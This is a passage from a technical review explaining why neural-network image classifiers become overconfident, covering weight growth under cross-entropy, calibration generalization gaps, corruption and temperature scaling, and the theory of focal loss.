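where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. These nearest examples determine the direction because of the exponential in the loss. An example with a score of 10 has about 150 times less influence on the next step than one with a score of 5, so late in training only the examples closest to the boundary matter. The training loss falls quickly, in proportion to 1/t, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit only at a rate of about 1/log t.

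In a linear classifier, the direction of the weights determines the predicted class, and their length determines the confidence. Both keep changing after the training error has reached zero. As the direction settles, the classifier may get more test images right, but the growing length raises the loss on every image it still gets wrong. This explains how accuracy could improve while the probabilities got worse in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t.

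The same logarithmic growth holds for multiclass cross-entropy on almost every separable dataset. For deep networks, the theory covers only special cases, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed. Soudry and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularization, far longer than usual.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
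|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm (the length of the weights taken as one long vector) grew roughly as the theory predicts for linear classifiers. It rose by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000. The validation loss more than doubled, while the validation error fell by over a quarter.

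By epoch 200, the validation loss had already risen by half, although the network still misclassified 0.6% of its training images. Overconfidence can therefore begin before training accuracy reaches 100%. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every training image that the network already classifies correctly, and these images far outnumber the misclassified ones long before the network fits them all.

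Soudry and colleagues argue that a rising validation loss shows only that the model's weights are growing, not that the model is getting worse, and they advise watching the validation error instead. That is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the model is getting worse for anyone who relies on its confidence, and they will find it harder to choose which epoch to keep.

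### Evidence that scale is the problem

If unlimited growth of the weights causes overconfidence, weight decay should reduce it, because it penalizes large weights. It gives the training loss a finite optimum, because at some point larger weights increase the penalty more than they reduce the cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of weight decay and found that calibration kept improving well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. ECE rose slightly only at the strongest setting. They note that designers at the time were using less and less weight decay, because networks with little of it tended to be more accurate.

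Recalibration results support the same explanation. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which can multiply each class's logit by a different number. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and vector scaling did almost no better than temperature scaling, which uses a single number for all classes. The logits were therefore all too large by approximately the same factor. Growth in the last layer's weights would have this effect, but so would growth in that layer's inputs.

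Mukhoti and colleagues measured the norm of the last layer's weights during training. Between epochs 150 and 250, the norm in the network trained with cross-entropy overtook the norms in otherwise identical networks trained with focal loss, just as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. This timing is consistent with larger weights causing the miscalibration, but it is only a correlation, and weight decay changes more about a network than the scale of its logits.

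### How can a proper loss lead to overconfidence?

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that the true probabilities minimise its expected value over all the images and labels that could occur. Training instead lowers its average over a fixed sample, which can lead the network away from those probabilities. Suppose people would label a blurry photograph "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" the rest. If the training set contains it once, with the label "cat", the loss on that example is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 1 rather than 0.8. With an endless supply of similar photographs, some would carry the label "dog", and full confidence in "cat" would produce a large loss on those. A network that goes through the same images hundreds of times can instead fit each label separately.

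On this account the network should still be calibrated on its training images, and Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that it usually is. They measured the ECE on the training set as well as on the test set. The training ECE stayed close to zero throughout training, even early on, when the networks still misclassified many training images. The test ECE can't exceed the training ECE by more than the difference between the two:

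$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + |\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}|$$

The inequality holds for any two numbers, but it is useful because it splits miscalibration into two terms. If the first term is near zero, the second, which Carrell and colleagues call the calibration generalization gap, accounts for nearly all of the miscalibration. In their experiments, this gap was never larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. A network with 3% training error and 5% test error should then have a test ECE of at most about 2%.

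Theory also gives a reason to expect calibration on the training images. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network's predictions are close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment to them would reduce the loss by much, and the converse also holds. Assuming that no such adjustment exists is weaker than assuming that training finds the true probabilities, which is unrealistic. Training can already rescale the logits through the last layer, so no simple adjustment should lower a well-trained network's training loss. On test images, however, a simple adjustment such as temperature scaling often does lower the loss.

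### The same network with and without fresh images

Carrell and colleagues' clearest experiment used CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They trained two copies of a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks. One copy trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, while the other trained on a million different images, once each.

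The copy trained on repeated images was well calibrated for about the first thousand steps, with an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20%. Then the gap between training and test error widened, and so did the gap between training and test ECE. By step 992 most of its confidences were 0.9 or higher, and by step 4,032 its training ECE was near zero while its test ECE was close to its test error. The copy trained on fresh images kept a low test ECE throughout. The two had the same architecture and number of weights, so reusing a limited set of images must have caused the difference.

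Carrell and colleagues found a similar result when they varied the size of the training set. They trained eight networks on 500 to 10,000 images, and the final test ECE rose almost linearly with the final test error. The bound also held for ResNets, DenseNets, MLP-Mixers and several other designs, and in a version of the experiment with ten classes and 25,000 training images.

If training continues forever on images that the network can fit perfectly, its confidence approaches 100% on practically every image, right or wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy then approaches 100% minus the accuracy, which is the error rate. This is why the test ECE ended up close to the test error. Some ordinary networks are near this limit. Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 4.95% and an ECE of 4.35%, so its average confidence must have been above 99%.

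Other networks have an ECE far below their test error. The same design on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, had a test error of 49.8% but an ECE of 15.3%. The generalization gap gives at best an upper limit on miscalibration, and for a network with many errors the limit may be too high to be very useful. It is more informative for accurate networks, which have little room to be overconfident because they are almost always right. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 0.44% on house numbers, where the network's error was 1.98%.

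Carrell and colleagues say that neither of their two findings is a universal law, and they can't yet state exactly when each holds. They trained their networks on synthetic images, without augmentation and with plain cross-entropy. Label smoothing, for example, sets targets below 1, so one shouldn't expect it to produce calibration on the training images. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that calibration carries over to test images under a stronger condition, namely that replacing any one training image would hardly affect the outcome of training. Networks that can memorise their training images generally don't meet this condition.

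### Does the network have to be too large?

A common explanation is that modern networks have excess capacity, with enough weights to memorise the training set. Much of the evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, varying the depth with 64 filters per layer and then the number of filters with 14 layers. ECE grew substantially with both, even where the larger networks made fewer errors. But the smallest networks were also somewhat miscalibrated, and Guo and colleagues stress that they "cannot claim causality".

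Design choices other than capacity also affected calibration. Batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale during training, made a six-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both high and low learning rates. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also found that size did not fully explain the differences in calibration between architectures.

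Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, took a more direct approach and studied a model that can't memorise anything. Logistic regression with d weights, fitted to n examples, is about the simplest probabilistic classifier there is. Bai and colleagues gave it ideal conditions: inputs with a Gaussian distribution, labels drawn from a true logistic model, and far more examples than weights. They prove that it is still overconfident. When d and n are both large and d/n is small, examples to which the model gives probability p, for any p above 0.5, belong to that class less often than p, by approximately

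$$C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}$$

where C_p is a positive number that depends on p. With ten times as much data, the overconfidence shrinks to about a tenth, but it doesn't change sign.

The reason lies in how the fitted weights ŵ differ from the true weights w*. Write σ for the logistic curve, which turns a score into a probability, and θ for the angle between the two sets of weights. Among all examples with predicted probability p, the true frequency of the class is

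$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_*\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

where Z is a standard normal random variable. If the fitted weights were perfect, the angle would be zero, the lengths would agree and the expression would equal p. With limited data it is lower than p for two reasons:

- The factor in front of σ⁻¹(p) is below 1, so the true scores are on average closer to zero than the fitted ones. The fitted weights are too long for how well they point in the true direction.
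- The term with Z means that examples with the same prediction have different true scores. Above 0.5 the logistic curve flattens out, so this spread lowers the average probability. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but an equal mix of scores of 1 and 3 averages only 0.84.

Simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the formula closely. The model was overconfident in every simulation, and more so with fewer examples.

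Bai and colleagues also fitted a softmax classifier directly to the pixels of real images, using 25,000 training images from five CIFAR-10 classes, and it was again overconfident on test images. They count this as a case with fewer parameters than data points, but the margin is small, since each image has 3,072 pixel values and five classes therefore require 15,360 weights. The simulations are a better test of what happens when data are plentiful.

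A classifier can be underconfident at some confidence levels even in this setting. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with one that bends upwards just above 0.5, and the resulting classifier was underconfident only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. They prove that no curve of the kind they consider can make a classifier underconfident at every level above 0.5.

Memorisation is thus not necessary for overconfidence, but capacity can still contribute to it. The error that Bai and colleagues derive is proportional to the number of weights per example, so it grows with model size if the amount of data stays the same. Their formula doesn't give the size of the effect in a deep network. Once the weights outnumber the examples, the training data become separable and the unlimited growth that Soudry and colleagues describe takes over. In both cases, overconfidence depends on capacity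 relative to the amount of data rather than on size alone, and Carrell and colleagues' experiment with fresh images shows the same for a Vision Transformer.

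## Why does corruption widen the gap between confidence and accuracy?

Overfitting explains much of the overconfidence on clean images, but corruption can make a classifier overconfident even if it never overfitted. Noise makes the evidence in an image less reliable, but a classifier fitted to clean images still weights that evidence as if the image were clean. Other corruptions have the opposite effect, so no single temperature can correct for all of them.

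### An ideal classifier on noisy data

A made-up example with a single feature illustrates this. Two classes are equally common. In the positive class, the feature x has a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and in the negative class the mean is −1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

$$-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

so the true probability of the positive class is σ(2x), where σ is the logistic curve. A classifier with the logit 2x outputs exactly these probabilities. It is right 84% of the time, its average confidence is also 84%, and no other classifier could be more accurate.

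Suppose a worse camera adds noise with variance 3 to x. The variance within each class rises from 1 to 4, which divides the log ratio by four, so the correct logit is now 0.5x. At x = 1 the classifier still assigns the positive class a probability of 0.88, but the true probability is 0.62. A value of 1 was fairly strong evidence for the positive class on clean data, but noise now often produces such values in the negative class too. The classifier had no fitting error on clean data, so overfitting can't be the cause.

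A loss of contrast can instead make the classifier underconfident. Multiplying x by 0.5 halves both the distance between the class means and the standard deviation of each class, so accuracy stays at 84%. The correct logit becomes 4x, but the classifier still uses 2x.

| Data | Correct logit | True probability at x = 1 | Accuracy | Average confidence | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
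| Clean | 2x | 0.88 | 84% | 84% | 1 |
| Noise of variance 3 | 0.5x | 0.62 | 69% | 88% | 4 |
| Contrast halved | 4x | 0.98 | 84% | 74% | 0.5 |

If noise of variance s² comes first and scaling by a factor c follows, the temperature that restores calibration is

$$T = c\,(1 + s^2)$$

With noise of variance 1 and halved contrast, T is 1, so the old classifier is still perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy drops to 76%, but the smaller feature values lower its confidence to match. In this example, corruption causes overconfidence only when it removes information about the class faster than it shrinks the logits.

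### Why a clean-image temperature does not transfer

A temperature fitted on clean images would be 1 for the ideal classifier, so it would not correct for noise or loss of contrast. For an overfitted network, it corrects logits that are too large on clean images, but those images contain no information about the effects of blur or noise.

Real corruptions also need different temperatures. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treated the clean ImageNet validation set and its 75 corrupted versions as 76 separate domains. Temperature scaling worked well when it was fitted to each domain individually. With one temperature fitted to all the domains together, a ResNet-50 looked well calibrated on the pooled images but not on individual domains such as the strongest Gaussian noise. Pooling can hide such errors because overconfidence in one domain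 cancels underconfidence in another.

Yu and colleagues then predicted a temperature for each image, using a linear regression from the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer to the temperature of the image's domain. They fitted the regression on clean images and severities 1 and 5, and tested it on severities 2 to 4. In a typical test domain, the ResNet-50's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points without recalibration, 4.0 points with the shared temperature and 1.7 points with predicted temperatures. The network's internal numbers must therefore contain some information about how damaged an image is, which the softmax doesn't use properly.

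This test was fairly easy because every corruption type also appeared in the fitting data at other severities. The benefit was also small for a Vision Transformer, whose average ECE fell only from 4.1% to 3.9%. On CIFAR-10-C, *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) likewise reports lower calibration error with a separate temperature for each image than with one temperature for all images. The average temperature was similar with both methods, so the benefit must come from how the temperature varies between images.

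### Fitting the temperature on damaged images

One could instead fit a single temperature on damaged images. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020), Tomani, Gruber and colleagues added Gaussian noise to held-out images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell to chance in equal steps. They tested 11 networks on other kinds of damage, mainly rotations, shears and zooms for CIFAR-10 and the common corruptions for ImageNet. The table gives the average ECE over all types of damage for four of the networks.

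| Network | No scaling | Temperature from clean images | Temperature from noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 |

The temperature fitted on noisy images gave a lower ECE than the one fitted on clean images for nine of the 11 networks. For EfficientNet-B7 and MobileNetV2, the clean-image temperature was worse than no scaling. This would be expected if both networks were underconfident on clean images, as EVA was in Hekler and colleagues' study. Tomani and colleagues computed one ECE for each type of damage, combining all strengths, so these figures may hide errors in opposite directions at mild and severe levels.

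On clean ImageNet images, however, the temperature tuned on noisy images left networks about as badly calibrated as they had been without any scaling, because a temperature high enough for severe noise is too high for clean images.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, found the same trade-off with pixelation. They fitted one temperature to a mixture of clean images and images pixelated at five severities, then tested it on other corruptions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This temperature gave better calibration than the clean-image temperature at high severities, but worse calibration at low ones.

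Their second method avoided most of this trade-off. It keeps one temperature for clean images and one for each of five severities of pixelation, and uses the temperature from the set on which the network's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the unlabelled test images. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, this reduced a ResNet-50's ECE to 10.7%, compared with 16.1% using the clean-image temperature and 22.3% without scaling.

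The method assumes that a given drop in confidence comes with the same loss of accuracy, whatever the cause. In the one-feature example, halving the contrast lowers average confidence to 74% without reducing accuracy, and a temperature chosen from noisy data with similar confidence could make the underconfidence worse. The method also did not help on Office-Home, a set of photographs, clip art and paintings of household objects, where the average ECE was 14.3% with it and 14.0% without recalibration. But the networks in that test had already trained on unlabelled images in the new style, so the problem was different from ordinary corruption.

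### Confidence infinitely far from the training data

Corruption moves images away from the training data, and a well-known theorem seems to imply that this raises confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the confidence towards 100%.

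The theorem concerns ReLU networks, which include many convolutional classifiers. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the logit of class k is a linear function of the input x, v_k · x + a_k, with slopes v_k and a constant a_k. The finitely many patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides.

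Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one never returns to it. The line therefore crosses only finitely many boundaries, and beyond the last one a single linear formula applies forever. There, the lead of the class k with the steepest slope along the line over any other class j is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

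This lead grows without limit as α increases, so the softmax probability of class k approaches 1. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which slows this growth but can't stop it.

The result applies to networks with a linear last layer and only ReLU or similar piecewise linear activations, and these networks can include convolutions, skip connections and pooling. No two classes may have identical slopes in the same region, because the difference between their scores would then stay constant. The result also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

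The effect also depends on normalization. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that it doesn't occur with layer normalization, which Vision Transformers use. Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside the network separately for each image, and this keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalization, which is common in ResNets, uses fixed statistics from the training set at test time and doesn't bound them. But bounded logits can still give very high confidence. With ten classes, a top logit of 10 and zeros elsewhere give a confidence of 0.9996.

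The theorem has a more serious limitation for image classification because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues scale them to between 0 and 1 and acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. A blurred photograph's pixels stay within that range, so it is only a finite distance from the training set.

They also tested how much scaling real networks need by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for an MNIST network. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid range, over 98% still received a confidence above 95%. Valid images far from any training image can therefore receive very high confidence. At a factor of 8.1, though, clipping sets about 88% of the random values to the maximum, which makes most of the image uniformly bright,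 unlike ordinary blur or fog.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

For ordinary kinds of corruption, however, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions tend to approach a constant as images become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best single prediction the network could make if it ignored its input. Under cross-entropy, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set, which is 0.1 for every class in CIFAR-10.

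Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, with three different losses. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its images from the training images and took the average probability it gave to the right answer. This is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell them apart and 1 if it does so perfectly. They then measured how far the networks' predictions were from the constant using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For equally common classes, it equals the logarithm of the number of classes minus the entropy of the prediction. Predictions were closer to the constant on less familiar test sets, and this trend was fairly consistent across losses and architectures.

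To explain it, Kang and colleagues examined the features, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training images produce features that lie mostly in the few directions on which the weights have a large effect. With rotated or noisy images, more of each feature vector lies outside those directions, so the multiplication gives smaller results. This shrinkage builds up through the later layers until the biases largely determine the output. When they computed what the last layers would output for features of zero, it closely matched the class shares.

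In the one-feature example, this shrinkage corresponds to the factor c, which lowers confidence. Because x is the only feature, all the noise added to it affects the classifier's output. The noise spreads out the values of x and raises average confidence from 84% to 88%. An image has thousands of pixel values, and much of its noise can fall in directions that the weights hardly use. The example is therefore a poor guide to whether confidence itself rises or falls on noisy photographs.

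Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead the network, had larger features than ordinary images and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it under impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. It predicted higher ages as this noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A corruption that resembles the evidence for some class can thus raise confidence. They say it is still unclear when the drift can be relied on.

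### Which account applies to corrupted images?

The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, while the theory of Kang and colleagues assumes bounded inputs. Both effects can occur in the same network. Kang and colleagues' theoretical model of shrinking features has no biases, and multiplying its input by α also multiplies its output by α. Scaling up an image with tiny features far enough would therefore still produce any desired confidence, but the limits on pixel values prevent that.

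The drift towards a constant better describes how networks respond to blur, noise and fog, and Hein and colleagues' own measurements on valid images agree with it. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on clean test images, 0.83 on smoothed noise, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. Each of the networks they trained on three other datasets was also less confident on every ordinary set of unfamiliar images than on its own test images. Confidence rose to nearly 100% only when Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would raise it.

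Lower confidence is not enough for calibration, though. Kang and colleagues measured how far predictions moved towards the constant, but not whether they moved far enough to match the loss of accuracy. Tomani and colleagues tracked both entropy and calibration while they sheared CIFAR-10 images increasingly strongly, until accuracy was close to chance. Entropy rose, so the networks became less certain, but ECE also rose because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy.

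If the predictions drifted all the way to the class shares, overconfidence would disappear, because a network that always outputs the class shares is calibrated, though useless. The networks in these experiments stay well short of that point, so their overconfidence can grow even as their predictions move toward those shares.

### How much comes from overfitting?

The one-feature example can include overfitting too. Suppose that training had produced the logit 4x, twice the correct size. On clean data, this classifier has an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 84%. Under noise of variance 3, its confidence is 94% and its accuracy 69%, a gap of 25 points. The ideal classifier has a gap of 19 points under the same noise, so overfitting accounts for about 6 of the 25 points, compared with nearly 8 on clean data. It adds less under noise because confidence can't exceed 100% and the overfitted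 classifier's confidence has less room to rise. Subtracting the clean gap from the noisy one would therefore slightly understate the effect of the noise.

Temperatures separate the two causes more cleanly here. Correcting for overfitting alone takes a temperature of 2, correcting for noise alone takes 4, and correcting for both takes their product, 8. A temperature fitted on clean data corrects for overfitting but not for noise. In a real network, the calibration error that remains on corrupted images after such scaling is therefore a rough measure of what corruption adds. For the CIFAR-10 network of Ovadia and colleagues, scaling removed more than half of the median calibration error, which suggests that overfitting contributed a large part of it on moderately corrupted images. The measure is rough because ECE ignores the direction of errors and because overfitting may do more than enlarge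 all the logits by the same factor.

Some evidence shows that corruption widens the gap beyond what a network's miscalibration on clean images would explain. Hekler and colleagues found that corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy even in networks that were underconfident on clean images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that, after temperature scaling on clean images, the calibration of Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers still declined more slowly on ImageNet-C than that of other networks. Better calibration on clean images therefore can't be the whole reason for their advantage.

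Measuring overfitting's contribution directly would require networks that differ only in how much they overfit. Carrell and colleagues trained such a pair of Vision Transformers, one on repeated images and the other on fresh ones. Testing both on blurred and noisy images would show how much overconfidence corruption causes in a network that is well calibrated on clean images, and how much more overconfident the overfitted network is. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

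## How does focal loss change training?

Cross-entropy training keeps increasing the logits for images that the network already classifies correctly. Focal loss slows this growth by giving those images much less weight, and networks trained with it are usually less confident. With unlimited data, focal loss would usually make a network underconfident. In practice, it can improve calibration by offsetting the increase in confidence that overfitting causes.

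### A loss for finding objects

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss to train object detectors, not to improve calibration. These detectors check up to 100,000 places in an image, and perhaps a thousand show only background for every one that contains an object. A detector soon recognizes most of the background, but cross-entropy still assigns each place a small loss, and the small losses add up.

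Suppose that the detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 at 1,000 background places and 0.1 at one object. Under cross-entropy the background contributes 1,000 × 0.105 = 105 to the total loss, and the object contributes 2.3. Focal loss multiplies each term by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class:

$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

The engineer sets γ, which is zero or larger, before training. With γ = 0, the extra factor is 1 and focal loss is the same as cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the loss at each background place falls by a factor of 100, so the background contributes 1.05 in total. The object keeps 81% of its loss, or 1.87, which is more than the whole background contributes.

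Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best for their detectors. They also point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. A mislabelled image usually has a low p, so it keeps nearly all its weight under focal loss.

### How strongly each image changes the weights

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed the same formula, with p taken from a softmax, as a way to improve calibration. Their main argument concerns the gradient, which determines how far each image moves the weights. Differentiating the loss with respect to p gives

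$$\frac{d\,\text{FL}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}\left[(1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p\right]$$

The derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p, so the bracket is the factor by which focal loss changes the gradient:

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

Mukhoti and colleagues state this result for the last layer. But the loss depends on the network only through p, so by the chain rule the same factor multiplies the gradient for every weight.

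| p | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 | γ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.00006 | less than 0.000001 |

With γ = 3, an image whose correct class has probability p = 0.2 produces a gradient 13% larger than it would under cross-entropy. The gradient can be larger because raising p lowers both −log p and the term (1 − p)^γ that multiplies it. At p = 0.9, the gradient is only 0.4% of its size under cross-entropy. Focal loss gives a smaller gradient than cross-entropy when p is above 0.37 for γ = 1, and above 0.25 for γ = 3.

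Cross-entropy and focal loss should behave similarly early in training and diverge as the network becomes confident. Mukhoti and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by measuring the size of the last layer's gradient for every training image. At epoch 10, the distributions looked alike for the two losses. At epochs 100 and 200, the gradients were smaller under focal loss.

The growth of the logits doesn't stop entirely, because the factor is above zero for every p below 1. How much it slows can be worked out for a single image with two classes. Let m be the lead of the correct class's logit over the other one. When m is large, 1 − p is about e^(−m), and the slope of the loss with respect to m has a size of about

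$$e^{-m} \;\text{ for cross-entropy}, \qquad (\gamma+1)\,e^{-(\gamma+1)m} \;\text{ for focal loss.}$$

Gradient descent on m then makes the lead grow like ln t after t steps under cross-entropy, and like (ln t)/(γ + 1) under focal loss. With γ = 3, the lead grows about a quarter as fast. This is only a rough guide, because all images in a real network share the same weights, but it suggests that focal loss acts much like dividing the logits by a constant. Weight decay should add to the effect, since it can balance focal loss's weaker push toward larger weights when the weights are smaller.

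Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, prefer an explanation based on curvature, how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, curvature fell steadily as γ rose in every architecture they tried. ECE was lowest at a moderate γ and rose beyond it, so less curvature isn't always better. They also trained a small two-layer network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy plus a direct penalty on curvature, and its ECE fell as the penalty grew. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about logits, because multiplying a loss by a small factor reduces its curvature, and a curvature penalty may itself keep the logits small.

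### Choosing gamma

The best γ may change as an image becomes easier, so Mukhoti and colleagues made γ depend on the current p. They wanted a factor above 1 for images with p below 0.25 and a factor below 1 for the rest. Their schedule, sample-dependent focal loss (FLSD-53), uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise.

The FLSD-53 schedule changes training less than one might expect. At p = 0.1 the factor is 1.35, compared with 1.29 for a constant γ of 3. Between about 0.13 and 0.2 the factor is lower than with γ = 3, although the schedule is meant to raise it. Above p = 0.2 the two are identical, and a network that fits its training set gets nearly all of its images past that point.

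A higher γ restrains the logits more, but Mukhoti and colleagues warn that a very high γ causes training to fail because the gradients vanish while predictions are still ambiguous. With γ = 7, for example, the factor is already down to 0.05 at p = 0.5, where a two-class model still gives both classes equal probability.

That warning seems too strong. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, trained ResNet-50s with γ = 7. Compared with cross-entropy, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.6% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 49.9% to 50.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. Kimura and Naganuma found the lowest ECE for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 at a γ of about 10. One likely reason is that with 100 or 200 classes, the correct class can often be predicted with a probability well below 0.5, so weak gradients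 beyond that point reduce accuracy only slightly. High values of γ do slow training, but the value at which this becomes a problem depends on the dataset and the network.

### The entropy argument

Mukhoti and colleagues also argue that focal loss favours spread-out probabilities. Write q for the label distribution, p̂ for the predicted one and H for entropy. For γ of at least 1, they prove that

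$$\text{FL} \;\ge\; \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p) - \gamma\,H(\hat p)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between labels and predictions. Cross-entropy minimises the divergence alone. On their reading, focal loss minimises it while also raising the entropy, and γ sets how much the entropy counts.

The proof starts from Bernoulli's inequality, by which (1 − p)^γ is at least 1 − γp. Putting this into the focal loss turns it into cross-entropy minus γ times a sum with one term per class, where class k contributes

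$$q_k \cdot \left(-\hat p_k \ln \hat p_k\right)$$

The last step replaces every q_k with 1, which turns the subtracted sum into the full entropy. The inequality still holds because this replacement cannot make the sum smaller.

But the last step makes a large difference when each image has a single label, as in ordinary training. Then q is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, so the sum before that step contains only the correct class's term. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss raises only this term. This term is largest at p = 0.37 and falls to zero at p = 1, so raising it discourages extreme confidence in the correct class but doesn't affect how the rest of the probability is divided. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class 0.7. The entropy is 0.61 if the remaining 0.3 all goes to one wrong class and 1.27 if it is spread evenly over all nine, but the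 focal loss is the same in both cases.

The inequality is also too loose to predict much about where training ends up. With ten classes and γ = 3, its right-hand side is −4.6 for a uniform guess and 0 for a fully confident correct answer, so minimising it would favour the guess. The focal loss itself is 1.68 for the guess and 0 for the confident answer, so minimising it favours the confident answer.

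In the CIFAR-10 experiments, entropy on misclassified test images was only slightly higher with focal loss than with cross-entropy. Smaller logits would also raise entropy, so the gradient factor can explain this result without the entropy bound.

### Why focal loss is not proper

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss, unlike cross-entropy, is not proper for any γ above 0, meaning that its expected value can be lowest at probabilities other than the true ones.

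The two-class case shows why. Suppose that among a large group of indistinguishable images, a fraction η belongs to the positive class. The network has to give them all the same probability q. The expected loss is

$$-\eta\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q \;-\; (1-\eta)\,q^{\gamma}\ln(1-q)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{g(1-q,\gamma)}{g(q,\gamma)}$$

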